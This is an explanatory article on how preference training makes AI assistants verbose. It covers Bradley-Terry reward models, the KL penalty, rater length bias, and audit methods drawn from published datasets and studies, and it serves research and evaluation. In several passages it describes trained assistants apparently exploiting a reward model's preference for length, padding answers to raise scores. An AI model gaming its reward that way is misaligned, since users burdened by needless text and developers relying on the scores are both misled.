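# Verbosity from preference training and its cost to users under cognitive load

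## How preference training works and why answer length matters to readers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of how they answer from preference training. People or other AI models compare answers to the same request, and developers use those judgments to make the assistant more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. This training tends to make answers longer. Some of the added text is useful, and some is verbosity, meaning text beyond what the reader needs.

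Suppose someone at the end of a night shift asks an assistant how to restart a frozen laptop. The 300-word reply opens with common reasons why laptops freeze, then explains how to tell a frozen screen from a slow program. Only the fourth paragraph says to hold the power button down for ten seconds, and advice on driver updates, a disk check and backups follows. Every sentence is correct, and a rater (a person who compares answers to produce training or evaluation data) could reasonably mark this reply above a one-line answer because it covers more. But the user, who has little attention to spare, has to find the one line they need in the middle of it.

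### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then tune it on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. The standard next steps, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), are to collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model that predicts those comparisons, and train the assistant to score well on that second model.

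For the comparisons, the assistant writes two or more answers to a prompt (the user's message), and a rater says which is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. Raters judge the answers only relative to each other, so the preferred answer may still be wrong. Some rating forms also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but developers commonly reduce the response to a win or loss before training. The training data therefore doesn't show whether a rater chose an answer because it got a date right or because it looked thorough.

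Raters cannot judge every answer the assistant will write during training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent with a one-point lead, and 88 percent with a two-point lead. To fit the model, developers minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. This quantity is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. Any feature of the text that helps predict the raters' choices can affect the score, and length often does.

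Reinforcement learning then uses the score to train the assistant. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because each answer gets a single score, with no separate scores for its sentences, training doesn't discourage a superfluous paragraph unless the paragraph lowers the score.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, and an assistant that trains too hard against it can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The aim becomes to maximize

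average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π_ref assign to the answers π writes. The smaller β is, the further the assistant can move from π_ref to increase its score.

The penalty limits the drift toward length but does not cancel it, and a slight preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the model. In the exact solution to this problem, which Lambert derives, the ideal assistant multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of log(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that the starting model writes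 the long and the short answer equally often. With β at 1, the ideal assistant writes the long one 55 percent of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds in favor of the long answer rise to e^2, roughly seven to one, and it appears 88 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and real training runs do not reach the exact solution.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers but skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the assistant so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against the starting model.

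Preference training is now one of several training stages. Other stages reward the assistant for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert assigns style, format and other qualities that are hard to specify largely to the preference stage, so it is the natural place to look for the cause of long answers. Developers use human raters and also LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in a rater's place. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and machine judgments went into the latest models.

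According to Lambert, answers grow because longer ones can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, and training fits the assistant to the average of many such people. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) similarly attributed the model's wordiness in part to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

### Length, verbosity and informativeness

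A long answer isn't necessarily bad or verbose. Length is a count of words or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the laptop's owner asks instead how to reinstall the operating system, the answer may need forty steps, and leaving one out could make the machine unusable.

Whether a text is verbose depends on its purpose, and even a short text can be verbose. In the reply "Great question! Frozen laptops are so frustrating. Hold the power button down for ten seconds," the first two sentences don't help the person who asked.

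Informativeness is how much relevant information an answer gives the reader. Adding "You will lose any unsaved work" to the one-line instruction lengthens the answer by six words that might change what the reader does next. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge at the start of *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in preference training, that optimizing for length may be legitimate where it brings more information.

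The difficult cases are true, relevant statements that the reader does not need yet. Advice on driver updates is informative to someone whose laptop freezes every week, and it would make a good second message, but in the first reply it gives an exhausted person more to read before they can fix the laptop. One measure of this surplus is excess length, which is how much longer an answer is than the shortest one that would be correct, clear and sufficient. If 20 words would have been enough for the frozen laptop, the 300-word reply has an excess of 280 words. People can disagree about the excess because they have to judge what counts as sufficient, and for whom.

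Lambert gives an example of how preference training can make an answer longer without adding much information. He compares two versions of Tülu 3, an openly published model, on the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The answer from the version without preference training has four paragraphs. The answer from the version with it has two introductory paragraphs, five numbered points, a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. A student might prefer the second answer for its headings and lists, and the added structure could be worth the extra reading. A reader who wanted only a definition would find it in the first sentence of either answer.

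### What extra text asks of a reader

The idea that extra text burdens readers draws on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the late 1980s from research on problem solving. The theory starts with working memory, where a person holds and combines a small amount of information at a time. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory.

Word count is a poor guide to that demand. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) applies the theory to conversations with chatbots and emphasizes how many elements a person must process at once and how much they depend on one another. Finding a name in a list of two hundred is tedious, but each entry can be checked on its own. Choosing between two mortgages is harder, even if the facts take only a few lines, because the value of a low rate depends on how long the borrower keeps the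 loan, which may depend on the fee for repaying early.

This kind of difficulty, which belongs to the subject itself, is called intrinsic load. Extraneous load comes from how someone presents the material. *The role of working memory for learning with context-personalized tasks*, a study of elementary-school learning, gives irrelevant text and illustrations as examples of what can raise extraneous load. Many accounts add a third type, germane load, for the effort of building lasting knowledge, though researchers dispute whether it is separate from intrinsic load. Germane load matters less here because the owner of the frozen laptop is not trying to learn anything.

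Restarting a laptop has almost no intrinsic load. Nearly all the work in reading the 300-word reply is extraneous, because the reader must keep the question in mind, check each paragraph against it, and set aside what does not apply. Putting the instruction first would remove much of that work even if the reply stayed the same length, because the reader could stop there. Cutting can also add work. If an answer about mortgages leaves out the exit fee, the borrower has to notice the omission and find the missing information.

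Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching, and applying it to people who want a quick answer from a machine extends it to a different setting. A student is supposed to work through the whole lesson, while someone using an assistant can skim, search the page or ask again. How much these options help probably depends on the user's temporary state, such as stress, fatigue, lack of sleep or divided attention, which can make reading itself harder.

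How much a long answer burdens readers also depends on what they already know. Explanation that helps a beginner can burden an expert, which researchers call the expertise-reversal effect. *Rethinking pre-training*, an article on teaching people with different amounts of prior knowledge, traces the effect to experts' organized knowledge of the subject. Novices need detailed guidance to build that knowledge, while experts have to process the same guidance and reconcile it with what they already know, for no gain. The effect also occurs in plain reading. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* recounts that people who know little about a topic understand it better from a more elaborated text, while people who know it well do better with a less elaborated one.

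The same sentence can be necessary for one user and verbose for another. "The screen will go black; wait a moment, then press the button again" reassures someone who has never forced a laptop to shut down, but a support technician doesn't need it, so no single word limit suits both. This difference in expertise doesn't settle how to answer tired people, because tiredness and expertise vary independently. An exhausted technician may want only the ten-second instruction, while an exhausted beginner may still need the reassurance and have less capacity to take it in.

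### Raters do not need the answers they judge

Preference training would capture much of this if the people choosing between answers were the ones who needed them, at the moment of need, but usually they are not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that InstructGPT's contractors "are not the users who generated the prompts", and that what a user intended could differ from what a contractor inferred from the prompt alone. OpenAI asked the contractors to do their best to work out the intention, and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that strangers still read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

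Researchers sometimes ask outside judges to imagine themselves in the user's place. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), a study of conversational style, researchers gave third parties a description of the setting and asked them to assess each dialogue as if they were the users. They also collected ratings from the actual participants and kept the two sets separate, because it was unclear whether an outsider's view reflects what the user prefers. A rater can imagine wanting to restart a laptop, but it is harder to imagine doing so at the end of a night shift, especially when a six-word prompt gives no hint of that circumstance.

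Raters also work under different conditions from users. A rater usually sees the competing answers side by side, which makes any omission in the shorter one easy to spot, while a user ordinarily sees only one answer. The rater is paid to read and does not have to act on the result. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the strains raters face, but that kind of pressure does not reproduce the user's situation. A hurried rater might take length as a sign of care and move on, or might resent the longer text and mark it down. Lambert lists the effects of the professional setting and of judging one pair after another as open questions about this kind of data.

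One remedy is to have users rate the answers, which companies already do to some extent through thumbs-up buttons and by occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better. But comparing two answers doubles the reading, and the users with the least attention to spare seem the least likely to vote. People who rate replies to their own questions may also reward the assistant for agreeing with them, and Lambert mentions this risk as a reason to ask whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

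Even with better raters, the standard method would not account for differences between readers that don't appear in the prompt. The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer. If a rested person and someone who has been awake for twenty hours type the same question about a frozen laptop, the same 300-word reply gets the same score for both.

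## Checking whether human raters choose longer answers

A reward model learns the biases in raters' choices, so a developer who suspects a bias toward length can start by checking those choices. A preference dataset usually stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, so the developer can count how often the longer answer won. But the longer answers may have won because they were better. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond any gain in quality from the added length, so detecting it requires separating the effect of length from the effect of content.

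### How to audit a set of comparisons

The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the longer answer won, leaving out ties and pairs of equal length. At 50 percent, length does not predict the raters' choices overall. A higher share has more than one possible explanation. In an invented example, two teams of raters judge the same 100 pairs, and each picks the longer answer 60 times. An auditor then sorts the pairs by what the extra text contributes.

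| What the extra text contributes | Pairs | Team A picked the longer answer | Team B picked the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the user needs | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Repetition or filler | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All pairs | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Team A picks the longer answer 80 percent of the time when the extra text is useful and 40 percent of the time when it is filler. Team B picks it 60 percent of the time in both cases. If useful text and filler are equally common, both teams pick the longer answer 60 percent of the time overall, but only Team B favors it when the extra text is filler.

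Grouping the pairs by length gap is a faster next step than reading every pair. The ratio of the two lengths measures this gap better than the difference in words, because 50 extra words double a short reply but barely change a long one. For each group, the auditor calculates the longer answer's win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins. If the win rate climbs with the gap, raters may be responding to length, or the much longer answers may have come from better models. It may fall at the largest gaps because raters lose patience or because the longest answers ramble.

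To find the cause, the auditor has to hold the content fixed. One way is to write a second version of an answer that gives the same facts in more words, then show raters both versions in random order and ask them to choose. For the frozen laptop, the short version would say to hold the power button down for ten seconds, and the long one would give the same instruction twice with a sentence of sympathy in between. If raters consistently choose the long version, they are rewarding length, or perhaps the sympathy, so the padding has to be written as carefully as the original answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, includes human judgments on similar altered pairs. It also helps to add a fact the user needs while keeping the length the same, to see whether raters notice information at all.

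Small biases take many comparisons to detect. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of telling a 55–45 split from an even one needs about 780 independent judgments, and more if each rater supplies dozens of them, because one person's choices tend to be similar. A bias of that size is worth detecting because training turned it into odds of seven to one in the previous section's idealized calculation.

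### Length in published preference data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written, but the models' summaries were also longer. To estimate how much the extra length helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the model that wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. They then set the ratio to one to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the trained models' win rate by roughly five percentage points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 percent of the time. Because a longer summary can cover more of the post, the adjustment may also discount some real quality.

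The strength of the preference varies across later datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. The preferred answers were longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters. That is a modest effect, but most pairs differed very little in length, so the average may understate how strongly raters favor length when one answer is clearly longer. HH-RLHF also mixes ordinary requests with attempts to draw out harmful replies. In response to those attempts, a brief refusal can rightly beat a long answer, which would offset a preference for length elsewhere.

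The differences are larger in a newer collection from the chipmaker Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, each with three to five raters. In the three English groups, preferred answers were on average 8.7 percent longer than rejected ones for general requests, 10.6 percent longer for science and mathematics, and 19.4 percent longer for programming. In the multilingual group, which covers 13 languages, the difference was only 3.6 percent.

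It is unclear why the multilingual raters differed. A separate company recruited them, and the answers they judged were shorter. Their prompts also came from an older collection than the general and science prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the programming prompts came from the same older collection and show the largest length gap. Nvidia asked the programming raters to check whether code had enough explanatory comments. Comments make answers longer, so part of these raters' preference for length may be a preference for comments.

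Wang and colleagues fitted one reward model to the English comparisons and another to the multilingual ones, then used each to train Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On three sets of test prompts, training with the English reward model made answers between 3.4 and 3.8 times as long. On one set, the average rose from 1,828 characters to 6,920. Training with the multilingual reward model changed the average by less than 5 percent on every set. The researchers suspect that the model exploited the English raters' preference for length and went far beyond anything in the data. They did not test this by changing the length preference alone, and the two reward models differ in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss a gap of 10 or 20 percent as small.

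The multilingual answers that raters preferred had more than three times as many headings as the ones they rejected, and the model trained on that data used more headings without writing more text. An audit should therefore count headings, bold type and list items as well as words. Otherwise, raters who prefer tidy layout may appear to prefer longer answers.

Raters' preference for length can also change direction as the length gap grows, which an average doesn't show. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a set of Chinese comparisons with 29 professional raters and plotted their choices against the length gap. The raters tended to favor the longer answer when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. On average, preferred and rejected answers were nearly the same length. Preferred answers were 2 to 4 percent shorter in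 the benchmark portion of the data and about 2 percent longer in the human-labeled training portion. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled a larger set of prompts for the same project, the answers it preferred were 16 percent longer. The human raters may have favored shorter answers at large gaps because people tire of long ones, but the weaker models in the pool may also have rambled when they wrote at length.

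### Lawyers and the lengthened drafts

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the length of answers and asked the same raters again, a test that none of these datasets includes. They mainly wanted to compare two ways of collecting expert opinion: choosing between two documents and scoring each document against a checklist. They recruited 51 practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 tasks modeled on work at large American firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors.

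For each task, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The levels applied to six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. In 1,530 side-by-side comparisons, the lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. However, that document was also longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, and an excellent draft typically had twice as many words as an intermediate one. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from these choices whether the lawyers recognized better work or just picked the longer draft.

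Yang and colleagues found no reliable trend when the pairs were grouped by length gap. The higher-level document won 64.0 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7 percent in the quarter with the largest (over 960 words). Its win rate was slightly higher in the two middle groups. This does not settle whether length influenced the lawyers' choices, because they may have noticed which document was longer without caring much by how much.

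To reverse the length gap, the researchers kept each excellent document and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer by the same margin. If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 900, the target for the new intermediate draft would be 2,100. The researchers still prompted the model for good or intermediate work and added only a word count. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged pairs they had seen before, with the new version replacing the old one, until the researchers had 300 new judgments.

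| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent draft won, original lengths | Excellent draft won, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent draft went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them. The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 41.1, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

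To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues used a simple model:

win rate before reversal = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after reversal = 0.5 + Q − L

L, the contribution of being longer, is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. Q, the contribution of every other difference between the drafts, is the average of the two win rates minus 50 percent, or 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66 percent of the excellent draft's original 20.3-point advantage, and the model predicts that the draft would win 57 percent of the time if the lengths were equal. These estimates are imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers, and the interval for the length share runs from about 44 to 94 percent.

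The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered. Yang and colleagues warn that the second assumption may fail. A longer draft can contain more useful analysis, and rewriting to a set length can change quality in other ways. A lawyer who chose the 2,100-word version may have found a relevant exception in it that the 900-word version left out. The experiment shows that experts' verdicts can change when a weaker writer is told to write more, but we can't conclude that two-thirds of their preference was bias, because nobody held the content fixed.

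### Why raters may favor length

Raters may prefer long answers because they assume those answers took more effort. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, for example by telling raters that a long answer took a second to produce. Wang and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that people assume a longer answer contains more relevant information.

There is better evidence on the effect of side-by-side display. The lawyers in the *JUDGMENTBENCH* study alternated between comparing drafts in pairs and scoring them one at a time against a checklist. The higher-level draft, nearly always the longer one, came out ahead in 66.9 percent of pairings when they compared drafts directly, but in only 54.2 percent when they scored them separately. This fits the idea that direct comparison favors longer answers. But the checklist also guided what the lawyers looked for, and it may have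 left out some of the qualities that made the better drafts better. A cleaner test would have people rate single answers without a checklist.

Instructions could push raters toward longer or shorter answers. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines rank completeness above clarity and generally favor answers with relevant additional explanations, but they also require a perfectly helpful answer to contain no unnecessary information. The Chinese raters were instructed to avoid excessive or redundant content, and their average preference for length was weaker. The two projects also differ in language, prompts and models, so this is only weak evidence that the instructions made the difference. A developer could test their effect by giving two randomly chosen groups of raters the same pairs and changing one sentence of the instructions for one group.

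Haste could also have led the lawyers to favor longer drafts. They spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison, although half the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. At 240 words a minute, those extra words alone would take two and a half minutes to read. Each draft appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer had sometimes read it already, but many of them must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favoring the longer draft, but their figures give this idea little support. The lawyers chose the higher-level draft in 64.9 percent of quicker evaluations and 70.8 percent of slower ones. If haste drove them toward length, they should have chosen the long drafts more often in the quicker evaluations. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the lawyers set their own pace and the slower ones may have been better at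 recognizing quality.

None of these studies varied raters' deadlines or compared their choices at the start and end of a shift, so they don't show whether tired raters favor long answers or grow impatient with them. Research on how stress affects comprehension can suggest an answer but can't confirm it.

Experience may also affect the choice. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-level, longer draft about 74 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for those with twenty years or more. Perhaps senior lawyers need less explanation, as the expertise-reversal effect would predict. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have practiced different kinds of law from the others.

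### When raters are right to prefer detail

Raters often have good reason to prefer longer answers. Legal advice that covers an unusual exception is longer than advice that ignores it, and the omission may seriously harm a client. In discussing their own results, Yang and colleagues argue that nuance and attention to edge cases may take more words. An auditor who treated every win by a longer answer as an error would push an assistant toward leaving out such details.

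Wang and colleagues also defend detail on practical grounds. They argue that a user reading on a screen can skip unwanted sections more easily than ask for missing ones, and that beginners gain the most from a full explanation. Their example is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with ordinary letters. The original model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training on the English data, it opened with a guide to the notation, then gave the tune, a line-by-line commentary, a list of software and tips on composing.

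Some of the added explanation, which a beginner might welcome, is wrong. It calls the closing note, written A4, a whole note, but the settings at the top of the tune make it a half note. Someone who knows the notation would skip the passage or catch the mistake, but a beginner, whom the passage was supposed to help most, would probably believe it. Every added sentence is also another chance for error, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may count it in the answer's favor.

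The argument about skipping also depends on who is reading and how much time they have. The Chinese raters completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, one every twelve minutes. Nvidia's raters could search the web to check facts and had to write 50 to 250 words explaining their view of each answer. These conditions are good for finding errors, and they give raters strong reasons to read to the end that a person who wants the laptop working again does not have.

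The dataset excludes requests from some of the people most likely to be under strain. Nvidia told raters to set aside any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and gave the example of someone asking what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. There may be good reasons for this, but it means the dataset contains no direct evidence of how long answers to such requests should be for a reward model to learn from.

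Quality control can also filter out ratings from people who prefer shorter answers. For each pair, Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The Chinese project had raters discuss their disagreements and settle them using the guidelines rather than personal judgment. Both procedures remove careless ratings, but if four raters like a thorough answer and a fifth finds it exhausting, they are also likely to remove the fifth rating.

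## Checking whether a reward model favors length

Most raters in the published data leaned only slightly toward longer answers, but a reward model's scores may reproduce, exaggerate or lose that preference. Developers can test a reward model more thoroughly than they can test people. Scoring an answer costs almost nothing, and the same answer always gets the same score, so they can change one feature of the text and measure how far the score moves.

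### Correlation between length and score

The quickest test is to score a large set of answers and calculate the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means that score has no consistent tendency to rise or fall as length increases. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted score against length for 4,000 answers and found that scores rose strongly with length. They had trained their reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which the preferred answers are on average only about three words longer than the rejected ones.

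It is safer to calculate the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt, over several answers, and then average the results. Preference data only compares answers to the same prompt. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this leaves the general level of scores for each prompt arbitrary. A reward model might therefore score every recipe three points above every trivia answer. Recipes are also longer, so pooling the two would produce a correlation even if length had no effect on the score.

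A correlation between length and score within one prompt can also overstate a grader's preference for length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 exam questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, in most cases against an official answer or marking scheme. For every grader, the typical correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74, but Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT's and the two sets earned almost the same average, 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks.

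Lin's explanation is that answers to the same question are both longer and better when they cover more of the required points. Twenty-four questions and two families of models are too few to rule out a small bonus for length, since Claude's extra words might have made up for weaker content. But the result shows that even a fair grader can produce a high correlation. A reward model with a low correlation can still be biased by length, because a bonus for padding short answers and a penalty for padding long ones can cancel out.

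### Scores within length bands

A closer test sorts answers into narrow bands by length and compares scores only within each band. This is especially useful for finding out what an assistant learned during training. In an invented example, short answers score 1.0 on average before training and long ones 2.0, and 80 percent of answers are short. After training, short answers score 1.1 and long ones 2.1, but 80 percent are now long. The overall average has risen by 0.7 points, from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that comes from better scores at a given length, and the other 0.6 comes from writing more long answers.

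With many bands, the calculation is

non-length gain = Σ w_b · (average score in band b after training − average score in band b before training)

where w_b is the share of all the answers that fall in band b. Dividing the result by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that did not depend on a change in length, which is about 14 percent in the example.

The calculation needs answers in the same length band from before and after training, and such pairs are scarce when training has lengthened nearly every answer. It also doesn't show why longer bands score higher. If longer answers contain more useful information, the shift to them is a real improvement, but the calculation still counts it as an effect of length.

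A related check, which needs no training run, is to compare a reward model's accuracy on test pairs where human raters preferred the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the raters on 80.7 percent of pairs when they preferred the longer answer, but on only 56.9 percent when they preferred the shorter. For a model built on Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 80.9 and 47.6 percent, the second of which is worse than chance. The models' overall accuracies, 70 and 66 percent, don't show this difference. Even a good reward model need not be equally accurate on both groups, though, because some of the raters' own choices may reflect length bias.

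### Rewriting an answer to change only its length

The padding test for raters also works on a reward model, and it is the most direct of the three. It is again hard to write two versions that differ only in length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes an instruction for a language model to add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. The model may still correct a clumsy phrase or make the tone more formal while it adds words.

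*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote the long version to be shorter, again changing nothing else. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any habits of phrasing that GPT-4o brings to rewriting should appear in both.

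Four openly available reward models scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers calculated two quantities over the N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1(score of long version > score of short version)

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(score of long version > score of short version) − 1(majority preferred long version)|

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in parentheses is true and 0 when it is false. Skew is therefore the share of pairs in which the long version scores higher, and miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Both measures are needed because the reward model and the human majority could each choose the long version half the time and still disagree on every pair.

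The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran this test on list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in an average of 39.4 percent of pairs, and the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. These averages describe the models' general bias toward surface features and shouldn't be used to measure length bias.

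The human figure for length is also imprecise. It comes from about 100 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, and the judges agreed with one another less often about length than about any other feature. In a sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the short version lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a figure of thirty minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, all in stilted prose. So even this rewrite changed the information and the style as well as the length, and some judges may have objected to the style.

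Not all newer reward models favor length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem, a language model produced a correct solution (averaging 171 words), a wrong one (averaging 184) and a wordier version of the correct one (averaging 477). The researchers then checked how often each correct version outscored the wrong solution.

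The oldest reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution no more often than chance when it was concise, but usually picked it when it was wordy. An audit that used only the wordy solutions would have made the model seem able to recognize correct mathematics. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

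One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still showed a positive correlation of 0.267 between length and score on a general benchmark. An auditor who relied on that correlation would have concluded that the model favored length and might have penalized length even further. The results also differ from the 60.1 percent that Bharadwaj and colleagues reported, but they used open-ended questions and tested models trained on an earlier Skywork collection. A reward model may well treat extra words differently in a proof than in advice about exercise.

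### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a reward model adds 0.003 points for every token, regardless of its content. A 300-token answer then scores 0.6 points more than an equally good 100-token answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer has a probability of σ(0.6), or about 65 percent, of being preferred. The shorter answer would have to score 0.6 points higher on substance to tie.

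Training can make the assistant favor the long answer by much more than 65 to 35. A lead of 0.6 points multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^6, or about 400, under the e^(r/β) rule for the ideal assistant with β at 0.1. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the ideal assistant would write about one short answer for every 400 long ones.

Real answers come in many lengths, so suppose instead that the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose also that quality has nothing to do with length. Multiplying this curve by e^(0.003 × length / β) produces another bell curve of the same width, with its center moved to the right by

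shift = 0.003 × 50² / β

The average answer grows by 75 tokens, from 200 to 275, with β at 0.1, and by 150 tokens with β at 0.05. The bonus is still hard to notice in an audit of the reward model's choices, because if two equally good answers differ by 50 tokens, the longer one would win only 54 times in 100. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the question, it rewards extra length in instructions for restarting a laptop as much as in instructions for reinstalling its operating system. If the developer starts another round of training from the more verbose assistant, the bonus adds the same number of tokens again.

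A win rate alone can't predict how much longer an assistant's answers will become. Doubling every score leaves the rankings, and so the win rate, unchanged, but Lamparth and colleagues note that it has the same effect on training as halving β, the weight of the penalty that restrains the assistant. The developer also needs to know the size of the score gaps and the value of β.

Lamparth and colleagues also warn that how much a reward model relies on length can differ between the fixed answers in an audit and the answers that training produces. For example, an audit might cover replies of 50 to 300 tokens, while the trained assistant writes replies of 1,000. A precaution that takes little compute is to have the assistant write eight answers to each prompt and check whether the highest-scoring answers are longer than average. A short training run gives more direct evidence.

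### Length in early training runs

Singhal and colleagues did this kind of investigation in 2023 with language models of 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train an assistant. The WebGPT dataset contains 19,600 human-labeled examples of answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies and was instructed to make one of them less helpful.

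Answers became longer in all three cases, and on WebGPT they more than doubled. The researchers then sorted answers into 20-token bands to see how much of the gain in score remained at a fixed length. They also trained assistants with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest at this length and falls as outputs get shorter or longer. The win rates below compare each trained assistant with the model it started from.

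| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training on the learned reward | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
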